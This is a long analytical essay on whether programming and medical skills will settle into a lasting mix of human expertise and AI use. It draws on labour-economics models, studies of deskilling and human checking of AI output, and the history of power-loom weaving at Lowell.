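# Will professional skills settle into a new mix of human knowledge and AI use? The evidence from coding and medicine

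## The forecast and what it would take for it to be true

Professional skill has long included skill with tools. Radiologists read images from scanners, and programmers write in languages that other software translates into machine instructions. Since the early 2020s, people in both fields have also begun using AI systems that produce text and code. Large language models learn from very large collections of writing. They draft programs, propose diagnoses and summarise patient records. Coding agents are AI systems that take on whole programming assignments, writing, running and correcting software over many steps with little human input.

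People who train, hire or license programmers and doctors now have to guess what those professionals will need to know in ten years. One forecast is that a new mix of human knowledge and AI use will form and then last. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) expect future software work to require "a mix of software skills, AI skills, and domain expertise". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the current partnership in software may be "very brief". He calls it a "centaur phase", in which a person working with a machine does better than either alone (Slashdot, *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*).

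### The forecast in its strongest form

A skill profile is the set of knowledge and abilities a job requires, and the weight given to each. A combined skill profile requires both human knowledge and the use of a tool, and the two depend on each other. *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed* (2025) describes an example in which developers use their experience with AI tools to recognise when the tool has reached its limit, and then need the communication skills to get the right help from a coworker. A surgeon who is good with spreadsheets does not have a combined skill profile, because the two skills do not depend on each other.

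The forecast begins with tools improving so fast that knowledge about them goes out of date within months. Employers then reorganise the work so that machines take the tasks they do well, while people specify the work, check it and handle unusual cases. Schools and employers find out which human knowledge still matters and teach it together with the tool. After that, new versions of the tool no longer require changes in training, and a professional can use the same mix of knowledge and AI for years. This could all happen while AI keeps improving. For example, a colonoscopy system that misses fewer growths still draws a box on the same screen, so the doctor needs to know much the same things to use it.

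*Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation* (2025) describes the end state most explicitly. Its mathematical model reaches a steady state in which AI does the routine work and the value of human labour depends on the ability to supervise and extend the machines. Whether real occupations would stabilise in the same way is disputed, but people in industry expect something similar. In *Developing a Roadmap to an AI-first Organization* (2026), a case study of embedded software development, staff named agent-building, AI use and prompt-writing as the competences their company most needed to build. They still ranked domain knowledge as employees' most valuable asset.

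An occupation can keep its jobs while the skills it requires change, so this forecast differs from the claim that jobs will survive, although people often confuse the two. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) reports that US employment in accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation doubled from 0.6 million in 1990 to 1.2 million in 2024, although a much-cited 2017 study had put the probability of computerisation in each of those lines of work at 97 percent or more. Yet skill at simple bookkeeping calculation, once well paid, now earns almost no premium. Secretaries kept their title while their tasks moved from shorthand and filing to expense accounts and event planning. Employment can even rise because a job has become easier. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) found that automation lowered wages and increased employment where it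 removed an occupation's expert tasks, and raised wages and reduced employment where it removed the inexpert ones. Employment figures are therefore very weak evidence of whether skills have settled.

The forecast could come true even if some old skills disappear. The physician Samir Grover thinks doctors will almost certainly stop learning some manual tasks, because requiring them is inefficient once a safe, regulated, automated alternative exists; educators have to choose which skills to drop, which to keep at a safe minimum and which to add. The mix of skills could leave out half of today's curriculum and still count as settled, as long as it stopped changing so fast and kept a substantial amount of human knowledge.

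### Three tests

The forecast comes true for an occupation only if three conditions hold together.

Skill turnover, the rate at which skills enter and leave a job's requirements, has to slow relative to the time those skills take to learn. Workers lose little if a menu layout changes every spring, because they can learn the new one quickly. But if knowledge takes five years to acquire and stays useful for only two, training never catches up. Economists and educators sometimes make the same point in terms of tool maturity, the stage at which a tool's abilities and ways of use change slowly enough for training in it to stay useful for years. A year without major changes would be weak evidence of maturity, because it could just be a pause between two big releases.

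Norms for practice and training also have to outlast several generations of AI tools. A professional norm is a shared rule, written or not, about how work is done, checked, taught and credited. For example, a second engineer must read every change before release, or a trainee must perform some procedures unaided. An AI policy that a hospital rewrites for each new model is a stopgap and doesn't meet this condition. Written rules can also remain in place after everyone has stopped following them, so records of what people do are better evidence than policy documents.

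The forecast also requires that people remain worth including. Either a person with the tool must keep doing better than the tool alone, or the work must need a person for some other reason, most obviously legal responsibility. If people add accuracy, employers have a reason to pay for the knowledge behind it. But if people remain only because the law requires someone to sign the report, how much they need to know depends on whether the law also requires enough competence to catch a bad result. If it requires only a signature, their knowledge could become very thin without anybody breaking a rule.

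An occupation can meet one condition by failing another. Turnover would slow nicely if the human share of the work shrank to almost nothing.

### Tools as levers for expertise

The labour economist David Autor made the best-known argument for a lasting human share. *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (Autor, 2024) defines expertise as the knowledge or competency a particular task requires, and argues that it commands a premium only when it is both necessary and scarce. On this view, tools mostly help people apply expertise they already have, and more powerful tools let untrained users do more harm. A pneumatic nail gun saves a roofer time but endangers a hobbyist. A video on replacing a fuse box helps viewers who can already tell that their own box differs from the one shown.

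In Autor's account, mass production wiped out much artisanal expertise and later created demand for workers who could master machines and follow rules. Computers then took over the rule-following. They also made information easy to get, which raised the value of the people who make decisions with it, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. Autor argues that AI could reverse this trend because it learns from examples the kind of judgement that nobody can write down as rules. With its support, people with solid but less extensive training could make decisions that elite professionals now reserve for themselves.

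The precedent for this forecast is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an additional master's degree who may diagnose and prescribe. US employment in that occupation nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Autor gives most of the credit to institutional work by nurses and doctors, who founded training programmes, set up certification and fought the American Medical Association over the rules on who may perform which medical tasks. Electronic records also helped. If that is the right precedent, better software will not produce a stable mix unless people also build such institutions.

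Autor concedes that tools can also destroy the expertise of the people who use them. Radar and two-way radio made air traffic controllers' knowledge valuable, but navigation apps made the street knowledge that London taxi drivers had spent years memorising less valuable. The National Academies note that there are as many of these drivers as ever, but that their earnings fell by about 10 percent when Uber arrived. It is much easier to tell afterwards whether a tool has made expertise more or less valuable than to predict it.

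Autor cites an experiment in which Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues randomly gave professional radiologists access to AI predictions at least as accurate as those of nearly two-thirds of the doctors in the study. The doctors' diagnoses did not improve. They overrode the AI's confident predictions and deferred to its uncertain ones. Autor concludes that radiologists need training in the tool. That may be right, but a hospital manager could conclude from the same result that the AI should read some of the images alone. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) cites more recent experiments in which a language model outperformed physicians at several kinds of diagnostic reasoning, and randomised studies in which access to a strong model still did not necessarily improve physicians' decisions.

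Autor describes the thesis as "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable", so citing it as a prediction goes further than Autor does. More importantly, Autor writes that expertise "is in constant flux", and the National Academies attribute its lasting value to its continual change. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, a later paper by Autor and colleagues, reports that 18 percent of US workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs introduced since 1970, and that such work pays more because it requires novel, scarce expertise. These findings are good evidence that people will stay useful but poor evidence that skill turnover will slow, and if anything they count against a slowdown.

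### Directing machines as an expertise

Autor's roofer could drive the nails by hand, but many people who work with AI now supervise work they could not do themselves. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) begins with that situation and argues that a new skill is forming. It calls this skill "orchestration expertise", the ability to guide, assess and verify what an AI system produces and to take responsibility for it. The paper's theoretical starting point is the Dreyfus Skill Model, an account of learning in which novices follow explicit rules and experts, after years of practice, see directly what a situation calls for.

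The main case is "Maya", an accountant with fifteen years in restaurant accounting. Her employer gave her three months to build a live revenue system in Power BI, a data visualisation program she had never used. At first she pasted in ChatGPT's code and nothing worked. She made progress once she asked the chatbot to teach her the steps and checked each result against her own Excel reports and the company's accounts. That is how she caught it returning a whole fiscal year instead of the days she had asked for. When she got stuck on the structure of her data, a financial controller she had met in a WhatsApp group walked her through it.

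Rousse and Scapini draw three stages from this. In awakening, practitioners realise that their old intuitions no longer fit the work. In calibration, they slowly test the tool where mistakes do little harm, against standards they have already mastered. Reimagination begins when someone asks whether the work should keep its present form.

Maya's story fits Autor's view fairly well. She could not program, but she knew what a correct revenue figure looked like, and that knowledge let her use the tool safely. The story is weak evidence, though, because it is a single anonymised case from an engagement that one of the two authors led, and existing accounts supplied the right answers. Checking is much harder without such a record. The idea does have some wider support. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, recounts Annie Vella's study of how 158 professional software engineers used AI, which found a shift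 from creating code towards a kind of verification distinct from ordinary reviewing and testing. Vella calls it "supervisory engineering work", which means directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting it.

Orchestration may not last, and Rousse and Scapini call it "institutionally fragile". The judgement it requires has usually come from years of junior work, and they cite studies in which entry-level jobs are shrinking in the occupations most exposed to AI, though economists still disagree about the cause. They propose an apprenticeship built around AI, with protected junior posts, real but limited assignments, regular human review and shared collections of AI failures. Their third stage also poses a problem for the forecast that skills will settle, because practitioners who keep redesigning the work will keep changing the skills it needs.

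Rousse and Scapini leave open whether the orchestrator role will last or is transitional, but they expect responsibility to endure. An engineer who delivers software promises that it will work, and to repair it and make amends if it does not. Both allow that machines might one day show convincing competence at this, but argue that even so, people should not hand it over completely. This is an argument about how society ought to arrange work. If enough people agree with it, a person could stay in the job even where the tool alone performs better.

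### Deskilling, upskilling and never-skilling

*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) distinguishes three risks in medical education. Deskilling is the loss of skills a clinician once had. Never-skilling, the worry about junior work, is the failure to develop essential competencies at all. Mis-skilling occurs when errors or bias in the AI reinforce wrong habits. Economists also use "deskilling" for a fall in the skill a job requires. A worker's skills and a job's requirements can each decline without the other. Upskilling is a rise in either one.

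These changes can happen together. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes a possible "restructuring" in which physicians' core competence shifts from memorising towards validating AI output, adapting it to the patient and overseeing its ethics. This is the closest of its possible paths to the forecast for medicine, but a doctor could make that shift and still lose the ability to diagnose unaided. Upskilling may also be temporary. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, an optimistic account of AI and the physician, describes the prospect as augmentation now and automation later.

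Evidence on this is still thin. The most familiar measurement of deskilling, a before-and-after comparison of unassisted colonoscopies at four Polish centres, is observational, and *The Capability Transfer* (2026) treats it as a single measured case. *AI as Teammate* (2026) finds no direct evidence yet of never-skilling in clinical trainees. It would be hard to detect, because trainees who never formed a skill would show no decline in it. Greengrass makes the related point that good performance with AI does not show what a clinician has learned, so clinicians also have to be tested without it. This lack of evidence matters for the forecast because many of the professionals who now work well with AI trained before it arrived. Their successors might add less to the same tool, so professionals working with AI could stop outperforming AI alone even if the AI did not change.

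### Why coding and medicine

Coding and medicine are useful to compare because programmers usually discover mistakes much sooner than doctors do and can change how they work much more freely. A programmer can often run automatic tests on new code within minutes and undo a bad change the same day, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe software as a sector with very few regulatory barriers. Doctors need licences, training places limit their numbers, and a missed diagnosis may stay hidden for years. Greengrass observes that some treatments are hard to reverse and leave little time to question the AI's reasoning first. *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce. A job postings-driven analysis* (2026) infers from the heavily specialised language of healthcare job adverts that AI has not yet reached deep into clinical roles, and attributes this to regulation, ethics and safety, though the wording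 of adverts is indirect evidence for either claim. Some software faults, however, surface only after months of use, and clinical paperwork can change quickly. If skills settle in both fields, the most likely cause is that the tools have matured. If they settle only in medicine, licensing and law would be the better explanation, which would give little reason to expect the same in programming.

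## Economic models of when skill demand settles

Economists have tried since the 1960s to predict how demand for skill changes as a technology ages. They developed most of their models with farm methods, factory equipment or office computers in mind, so applying them to programmers and doctors takes some guesswork. Most of the models also concern how much education or expertise employers will pay for, not whether the skills in a job stay the same.

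### Education as the ability to keep up

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, ranked jobs by how much adaptation to change they require. They put running a power saw and diagnosing a fault in a car at the bottom, because the judgements these jobs require stay much the same from year to year. They put jobs that require keeping up with improving technology near the top. A job that changes little can still take a lot of education to learn, but they thought education mattered most in jobs that require the most adaptation, because educated people are better at telling which new methods are worth adopting.

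Nelson and Phelps drew their evidence from American farming. Better-educated farmers tended to adopt productive innovations earlier, while farmers who learned less from technical journals sensibly waited to see whether a method worked for others. Nelson and Phelps admit that part of this correlation may be spurious, since prosperous and progressive farming families could also afford more schooling.

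They then built two small models. Let T be the best technology available in theory, which improves at a constant rate λ, and let A be the technology in use. In the first model, practice runs a certain number of years behind theory:

A(t) = T(t − w(h))

Here h is the average education of the people in a position to innovate, and the lag w gets shorter as h rises. If λ is zero, the best technology today is the same as it was ten years ago, so there is no gain from shortening a ten-year lag. Education therefore has a return only while technology improves, and the return is higher when technology improves faster.

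The second model is a bit more realistic, because people adopt new methods faster when they have more to gain:

dA/dt = Φ(h) × (T − A)

Each year, the technology in use (A) closes a fraction Φ of its gap with theoretical technology (T), and this fraction is larger when managers have more education (h). In the long run, A grows at the same rate λ as T, and the gap (T − A)/A settles at λ/Φ(h). Suppose that more education doubles Φ from 0.1 to 0.2. If theoretical technology improves by 2 percent a year, the long-run gap shrinks from 20 to 10 percent, and the technology in use ends up about 9 percent more advanced. If it improves by 10 percent a year, the gap shrinks from 100 to 50 percent, and the technology in use ends up about a third more advanced.

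Medical school would still have value once AI tools matured. Nelson and Phelps modelled only the part education plays in adopting new methods, but they accept that it also helps people do jobs that never change. A surgeon needs anatomy whether or not the scanner improves. In the long run of their model, the gap between theory and practice stays constant while both keep moving. The demand for people who can keep up therefore settles, but the mix of skills keeps changing because people go on learning new methods for ever.

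The prediction would fail if education stopped determining how fast new methods spread, which seems a real possibility with AI. Maya, the accountant in Rousse and Scapini's case, learned an unfamiliar program partly by asking a chatbot to teach her. If people can learn new features well enough from the tools themselves, the lag could shrink for everybody, and the premium for adaptable people could fall even while the technology was improving quickly.

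T. W. Schultz made a broader version of the argument in a 1975 article on the value of "the ability to deal with disequilibria". Klein and Cook (2006), in *T.W. Schultz and the Human-Capital Approach to Entrepreneurship*, explain that Schultz was responding to economists' tendency to assume that markets return to equilibrium straight after a shock. In practice this takes time, and people differ in how well they reallocate their land, money and hours in the meantime. Schultz's main example was farmers in a modernising economy, who face repeated changes they did not cause. He treated their skill at adjusting as human capital, which education and experience can increase. Its value depends on how much there is to gain from adjusting, so it should fall as conditions settle.

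Klein and Cook object to Schultz's use of the returns to education as evidence, because those returns might come from educated people being more efficient at fixed tasks. If so, employers would have no particular reason to want less education once methods stopped changing.

Schultz's argument also affects what schools should teach. Bowman (1993), in *The Economics of Education in a World Of Change*, points out a paradox in it. Specialisation produces much of the economic progress that unsettles people's work, yet a general education best prepares them to cope with that progress. Bowman answers that people can specialise more, provided they first get a high level of general education. Bowman also cites Sherwin Rosen's point that a specialised skill pays better the more its owner uses it, because it costs the same to learn however much it is used. A way of working with coding agents that lasts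 ten years could easily earn back the cost of a six-month course, while one that lasts a year probably would not. David Deming and Kadeem Noray later modelled this trade-off between learning and obsolescence directly.

### Old equipment and educated workers

Nelson and Phelps were interested in who adopts a technology first. Bartel and Lichtenberg (1985), in *The Comparative Advantage of Educated Workers in Implementing New Technology*, studied the next stage, when a whole workforce has to make the technology work. They assumed that when a technology is new, nobody is sure what doing the job well involves, and that this uncertainty declines with experience. They also assumed that educated workers have their biggest advantage when uncertainty is high. Demand for educated workers, relative to other workers, should therefore fall as a technology ages.

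An example they quote from 1967 is about programming. Many of the first computer programmers were mathematicians with doctorates, but by the 1960s employers were hiring high school graduates. Similarly, early transistor makers needed chemical engineers to constantly watch the vats where crystals grew, and later replaced them with less educated workers.

To test the idea more widely, Bartel and Lichtenberg used data on 61 US manufacturing industries in 1960, 1970 and 1980 to estimate the share of each industry's labour costs that went to workers with more than a high school education. They had no direct measure of experience with a technology, so they used the average age of the industry's equipment. Their regressions controlled for permanent differences between industries and for changes common to all of them, such as the general rise in education. They therefore tested whether the educated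 workers' share of labour costs grew less than average in industries whose equipment aged more than average.

Each additional year of equipment age was associated with a fall of about 0.9 percentage points in the educated share. With controls for capital and output, the fall was 0.65 points, just short of statistical significance at the 5 percent level. The age of buildings had no significant effect, as one would expect if new technology comes mostly in machines. The relationship was stronger in industries that spent heavily on research, where new machines are more likely to contain new technology.

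Equipment age has a meaningful but not large effect on educated workers' share of labour costs. In 1980 makers of wooden containers had the oldest equipment, at 8.7 years on average, and makers of electronic components had the newest, at 5.2 years. Educated workers received 31 percent of labour costs at the container makers and 43 percent at the component makers. Equipment age accounts for only 18 percent of that difference.

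Bartel and Lichtenberg also considered whether growing industries were simply hiring young people, who had more schooling. When they looked within age groups and allowed for research spending, the relationship held for workers under 45 and disappeared for older ones. One of their explanations is that education eventually stops helping people adapt, so educated workers who left school more than 25 years earlier cope with new technology no better than their less educated colleagues.

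A bigger problem with using this result to predict the future is that Bartel and Lichtenberg observed every industry in the same three years, so older equipment had always been bought earlier. They therefore could not tell whether demand for educated workers fades as people get used to a machine, or whether each newer generation of machines permanently raises that demand. They favoured the first explanation but said that their data could not settle the question.

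AI tools may also be replaced too often to mature. A factory might run the same lathe for ten years, but a software company can replace the model behind its coding agent several times in one year. Bartel and Lichtenberg expected demand for educated workers to fall only once a technology had matured, so industries that kept introducing new technology would keep needing these workers.

### Building a technology and then maintaining it

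Beaudry, Green and Sand (2013), in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, give a different reason why demand might rise and then fall. They treat information technology as a general purpose technology, meaning one that, like electricity, changes work in almost every industry. In their model, people in cognitive occupations (managers, professionals and technicians) build up organisational capital, the stock of systems and ways of working that lets a firm use the technology. The stock changes according to a simple rule:

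dΩ/dt = L − δΩ

Ω is the stock of organisational capital, L is the amount of cognitive work and δ is the fraction of the stock that wears out each year. Once the firm has as much organisational capital as it wants, it needs cognitive work only to replace what wears out.

For example, a hypothetical firm has 100 units of organisational capital and needs 10 units of cognitive work a year to replace the tenth that wears out. A new technology then makes it worth having 150 units, so the firm adds 10 a year for five years. Its demand for cognitive work jumps to 20 units in the first year and reaches 24 in the fifth. Once the firm has 150 units, it needs 15 units of work a year to maintain them, which is more than before the new technology but far less than at the peak.

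The full model also assumes that organisational capital replaces routine labour and that workers move to whichever job pays them best. When demand for cognitive work drops, some highly educated people take routine jobs, and less educated people end up out of work. Average wages may hardly move, because the people who leave employment were the lowest paid.

US survey data up to 2013 fit this story fairly well. Relative to the size of the workforce, employment in cognitive occupations grew strongly from 1980 to about 2000 and then flattened, although the workforce kept getting more educated. College graduates moved back towards routine and manual work. Investment in computers fell as a share of the economy after 2000, and investment in software stopped rising. Beaudry and colleagues concede that the overall employment figures could also reflect an unusually big boom between two bad recessions,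 rather than a lasting change. Their data also end well before the current spending on AI.

Their idea of maturity is close to tool maturity in AI. The model only requires innovation to slow down, and they note that inventors kept improving electrical technology long after the main part of the national grid was in place. The model also gives a reason to be careful about interpreting today's job market. The embedded-software staff who named agent-building among the skills their company most needed may have been describing construction work, which will shrink once the agents are running.

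How far demand falls depends heavily on δ. If ways of working with AI went out of date so quickly that half the stock needed replacing every year, the same firm would start at 50 units of cognitive work, peak at 80 and settle at 75, so there would hardly be a bust. Another general technology could also arrive before the firm had finished installing this one, and start a new boom.

### A steady labour share with changing tasks

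Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model a race between automation, which moves tasks from people to machines, and the creation of new tasks that people do better. According to Autor and Thompson's summary of such models, automation lowers the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, though higher productivity may raise wages enough to make up for some of the loss. New tasks push the labour share back up. If both processes run at the same speed, it can stay steady indefinitely.

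In a simplified version of the model, tasks lie on a line from N − 1 to N, with the newest at the top. Machines do every task below a point I, and people do the rest. New tasks raise N and push the oldest tasks out of use, while automation raises I. If buyers spend the same amount on every task, labour's share of income is N − I, which stays constant as long as N and I rise by the same amount.

Suppose there are 100 tasks, of which people do 60, so workers receive 60 percent of income. Every year machines take over the two oldest human tasks, two new human tasks appear, and two old machine tasks drop out of use. The labour share stays at 60 percent, but after 30 years people no longer do any of the tasks they began with. If the pace triples to six tasks a year, the labour share is still 60 percent, but all the original human tasks are gone after 10 years. At that pace, by the time a student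 finished a five-year degree, machines would have taken over 30 of the 60 tasks that people did when the course began.

A steady labour share is therefore no better than employment figures as evidence that skill profiles have settled. Economists who say the labour market will adjust to AI and doctors who say their training will keep going out of date could both be right.

This example probably exaggerates how much people have to relearn, because new tasks often call for old knowledge. A radiologist who stops measuring tumours by hand and starts checking a machine's measurements still uses the same anatomy. The tasks workers do can therefore change much faster than the knowledge they need. This is the most hopeful reading of the model for the forecast. But nothing guarantees that automation and new tasks will advance at the same pace. If AI learned new tasks almost as soon as they appeared,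 *I* would catch up with *N* and the human share would shrink.

### Which tasks the machine takes

Autor and Thompson's model explains why automating similar work can have opposite effects on two occupations. It assumes that anyone who can do a task can also do every easier one. Each occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a worker must be able to do all those that machines do not. Entry to the occupation therefore depends on being able to do the hardest remaining task.

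Their main example compares two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, the harder part of their job. Inventory clerks lost work such as checking stock against specifications and calculating prices. They kept mostly counting, stocking and weighing, which almost anyone can do.

| Occupation in the US | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
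|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

More people worked as inventory clerks, for less money, because the job became easier to enter. The accounting clerks' job became harder to enter, and the smaller number who could still do it earned more. (Accounting employment doubled in the National Academies' figures, but those cover accounting and tax preparation more broadly.) Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer of them, a possibility their model rules out by assumption.

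They found the same pattern across 303 occupations by comparing official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They scored each task's expertise by its vocabulary, treating rare words that belong predictably to one specialised field, such as masonry or ornithology, as signs of expertise. The number of tasks also mattered separately from expertise, and occupations that gained tasks tended both to grow and to pay more.

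For programmers and doctors, the direction of change depends on which tasks AI leaves them. Programming becomes more like the accounting clerk's job if AI handles routine code and people still make the hard design decisions, and more like the inventory clerk's if AI handles the design and people are left to click through the finished product for obvious faults.

In the model, automation moves from an occupation's easier tasks to its harder ones, with no built-in stopping point, so pay in the same occupation could rise and then fall. While machines are doing only the easier tasks, experts become more productive and their wages can rise. Once machines can also do the hardest task, anyone can do what is left, and pay falls to the level of other inexpert work. Rising pay for senior programmers would therefore be compatible with either a lasting role for them or one that is about to disappear.

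Two of its assumptions may not hold for AI. Employers may be able to split up a job's bundle of tasks, for example by giving a doctor's remaining routine tasks to a nurse, in which case automation need not change the job as the model predicts. Expertise may also not follow a single ranking, since a mediocre programmer could turn out to be better than a brilliant one at giving instructions to a coding agent.

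### When AI reduces the skill a task needs

*Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) models one person doing one task. The person works out what the task requires, gives the AI an input, judges the output, and then accepts it, edits it or tries again. Skill can make a difference in writing the input, judging the output and editing it. If none of these takes much skill, a novice with the tool can do about as well as an expert. Crowston and Bolici call this a levelling effect and treat it as deskilling, in the sense that the task requires less skill. If judging and editing are difficult, experts get more out of the tool than novices do, and the AI has a multiplier effect.

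The studies they review mostly fit. In one, an AI assistant read customer service chats and suggested documents that might solve the customer's problem. Novice and low-skilled agents resolved 34 percent more issues an hour, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. The agents did not have to write prompts and could easily see whether a suggestion was relevant. In another study, an AI system proposed billing codes for medical records. Experienced workers gained more from it because they could dismiss wrong suggestions faster.

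A third study shows how fully automating one step can raise the skill needed for the rest. An AI system made the first call to potential credit card customers, and human agents spoke only to those who seemed interested. The top agents were 2.8 times as likely to make a sale as the bottom ones, because they were all left with the difficult part of the job.

Crowston and Bolici expected skill at prompting to matter too, but they found no study in which better prompting gave experienced workers an advantage. This evidence is weak because few of the studies gave people much freedom in what they typed, but it suggests that the human part of a combined skill profile may mainly be knowing the subject well enough to judge the output, which would benefit people who already have that knowledge.

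Crowston and Bolici describe part of their model as speculation, and the model does not account for a tool improving over time. A tool that multiplies expertise today could level it in a few years if its output gets better and needs less editing. Levelling could also lead to never-skilling, and they ask who would solve new problems if no experts were still doing the task. The arrangement could therefore look stable until the problems changed.

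### When a human checker helps

If people's remaining contribution is to judge AI output, it matters whether their judgement improves the result. In an illustrative example, an AI gives a wrong answer in 10 percent of cases. A human checker corrects 60 percent of those errors but also replaces 2 percent of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones. The checker therefore fixes 6 cases in every 100 and spoils 1.8, which raises accuracy from 90 percent to 94.2 percent.

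The AI then improves until it is wrong in only 2 percent of cases, and the checker stays exactly as good as before. Now the checker fixes 1.2 cases in every 100 and spoils 1.96. Accuracy falls by 0.76 points, from 98 percent to 97.24 percent. If p is the AI's error rate, c the share of errors the checker catches and w the share of correct answers the checker wrongly overrides, the general formula is:

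change in accuracy = pc − (1 − p)w

The checker helps only while p is greater than w/(c + w), which here is about 3.2 percent. Below that, the checker makes results worse, even if the person's skill hasn't declined. Chess is the usual example of machines becoming too good for human corrections to help.

The example assumes the checker's performance stays fixed, but real checkers may improve. With the AI wrong in 2 percent of cases, this checker would break even by reducing wrong overrides from 2 percent to about 1.2 percent, or by catching 98 percent of the AI's errors. Reducing wrong overrides looks much more achievable. A hospital could tell doctors to override the AI only when they are very sure, but they would then probably catch fewer errors too.

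Checkers can also get worse as the AI gets better. Crowston and Bolici describe an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed job applications with AI systems of different quality. Expert recruiters with the less accurate system were more likely to examine the applications carefully themselves, and were more accurate than those who had the better system and did not look carefully. If this is common, c falls as p falls, and the checker stops being useful sooner than the example suggests.

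The example also treats every error as equally bad. Suppose the AI's errors are missed cancers and the checker's are unnecessary follow-up scans. At the lower error rate, the checker prevents 12 missed cancers in every 1,000 cases and causes about 20 unnecessary scans. Accuracy goes down, but most patients would accept that trade. Leaving aside the cost of their time, the checker is worth having whenever a missed cancer is more than about 1.6 times as bad as an unnecessary scan.

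Finally, someone may have to be accountable for the result. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis may want a doctor who can explain the decision and take responsibility for it, and the law may require one. A hospital would then keep a doctor even if the doctor made diagnoses slightly less accurate, and it would have a strong reason to teach doctors when not to override the AI.

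## Past cases in which a lasting mix of skills formed

Several occupations have already gone through a change similar to the one forecast. A machine took over much of the work, people spent years finding out what was left for them to do, and the new mix of skills then lasted for decades. People cite these cases because the mix lasted, so we can't use them to estimate how often that happens. They are more useful for studying how long the mix took to form and what kept it in place.

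### Weaving at Lowell

A handloom weaver raised and lowered the lengthwise threads, passed the crosswise thread between them with a shuttle, and beat each new thread into place. The first power looms did all of this. According to Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, the weaver still had to replace empty bobbins, repair broken threads, free stuck shuttles and notice faults before they ruined much cloth. A loom that could weave four yards an hour produced three if it ran 75 percent of the time, but a new weaver might keep it running only 20 percent of the time.

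In the mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, each weaver at first tended about two looms. The mills began experimenting during a depression in early 1842, and from June the Lawrence Company permanently assigned its weavers three looms each. The weavers could not keep up, so the mills slowed the looms by about 15 percent. About a year and a half later, the looms were back at their old speed and each produced nearly as much cloth as before, so each weaver produced about 50 percent more.

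The company kept the same looms until 1867, apart from possible retrofits, so this is an unusually clear example of people learning to get more out of a fixed tool. In the weaving room that Bessen studied, output per weaver grew by 2.9 percent a year between 1835 and 1855. Inventions account for at most 0.3 percentage points of that growth, and the ordinary substitution of machines for labour accounts for about 0.1. Bessen attributes most of the rest to learning on the job, as weavers got better at anticipating stoppages and dividing their attention between looms.

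Nobody measured those skills directly, and some historians think the mills just made the weavers work harder. Bessen's best evidence against this is the timing. The company paid by the piece and cut the rate from August 1842, so weavers had the most incentive to work hard in June and July, but output per weaver showed no clear trend until early 1844. The delay also roughly matches the time new weavers took to learn. Weavers may well have worked harder too, but the extra effort seems to have raised output only once they had the skill.

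The mills could have taught this skill years earlier, but training was expensive. By Bessen's figures, a mill lost about 2,800 yards of cloth while a new weaver learned to run two looms, and about 10,500 yards while one learned to run three. In a simple model of the owner's decision, the most profitable number of looms per weaver rises with

w × T / p

Here w is the wage, T is how long a weaver stays and p is the value of weaving a yard of cloth. Higher wages make saving labour more worthwhile, a longer stay gives the mill more time to recover the cost of training, and cheaper cloth makes the lost output less costly. By 1842 cloth prices had fallen relative to wages and weavers were staying longer.

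The mills also changed whom they hired. According to Bessen's *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers* (2003), most weavers before 1842 were literate farm girls from New England who worked in the mills temporarily. Afterwards the mills increasingly hired local residents, including illiterate and Irish workers. Literate weavers learned new technology faster, but local workers stayed longer. The advantage of literacy declined over time, much as Bartel and Lichtenberg would expect for an aging technology. Company policies and social institutions adapted slowly.

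Weavers later ran more and more looms, as Bessen's figures for comparable coarse cloth show. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Year | Mills | Looms per weaver | Yards per loom-hour | Yards per weaver-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1810 | Handloom (estimate) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1835 | Lawrence Company | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7 |
| 1855 | Lawrence Company | 3.4 | 3.8 | 13 |
| 1879 | Six water-powered mills | 5.1 | 3.7 | 19 |
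| 1901 | Three mills | 7.3 | 5.1 | 37 |

In 1890, as in 1842, a weaver watched several machines and fixed what went wrong, although a device that stopped the loom when the crosswise thread broke had made some of the watching easier. This mix of skills took roughly a generation to form after the first American power looms, and it lasted at least until 1895, when an automatic loom that changed its own bobbins appeared.

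Wages and unions shaped the mix as well as the looms. English mills used similar machines but gave each weaver fewer of them. English wages were lower and unions resisted adding looms, so owners ran the machines faster instead. In *Toil and Technology*, Bessen (2015) reports that factory wages stagnated for decades and rose sharply only after technical skills and training became standardised. Until then, what a worker learned in one job was often of little value to other employers, so they had no reason to pay more for it.

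Katz and Margo describe the conventional view that nineteenth-century technology mostly deskilled manufacturing work. Bessen (2011), in *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?*, argues that mechanisation removed some of the weaver's tasks, along with the skills those tasks required, but made skill at the remaining tasks pay better. Both views can be right, because the gains and losses often went to different people. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), power looms displaced several hundred thousand skilled, well-paid handloom weavers within a few decades, and fewer workers replaced them. A lasting mix of skills may therefore do little to help the people who had the old skills.

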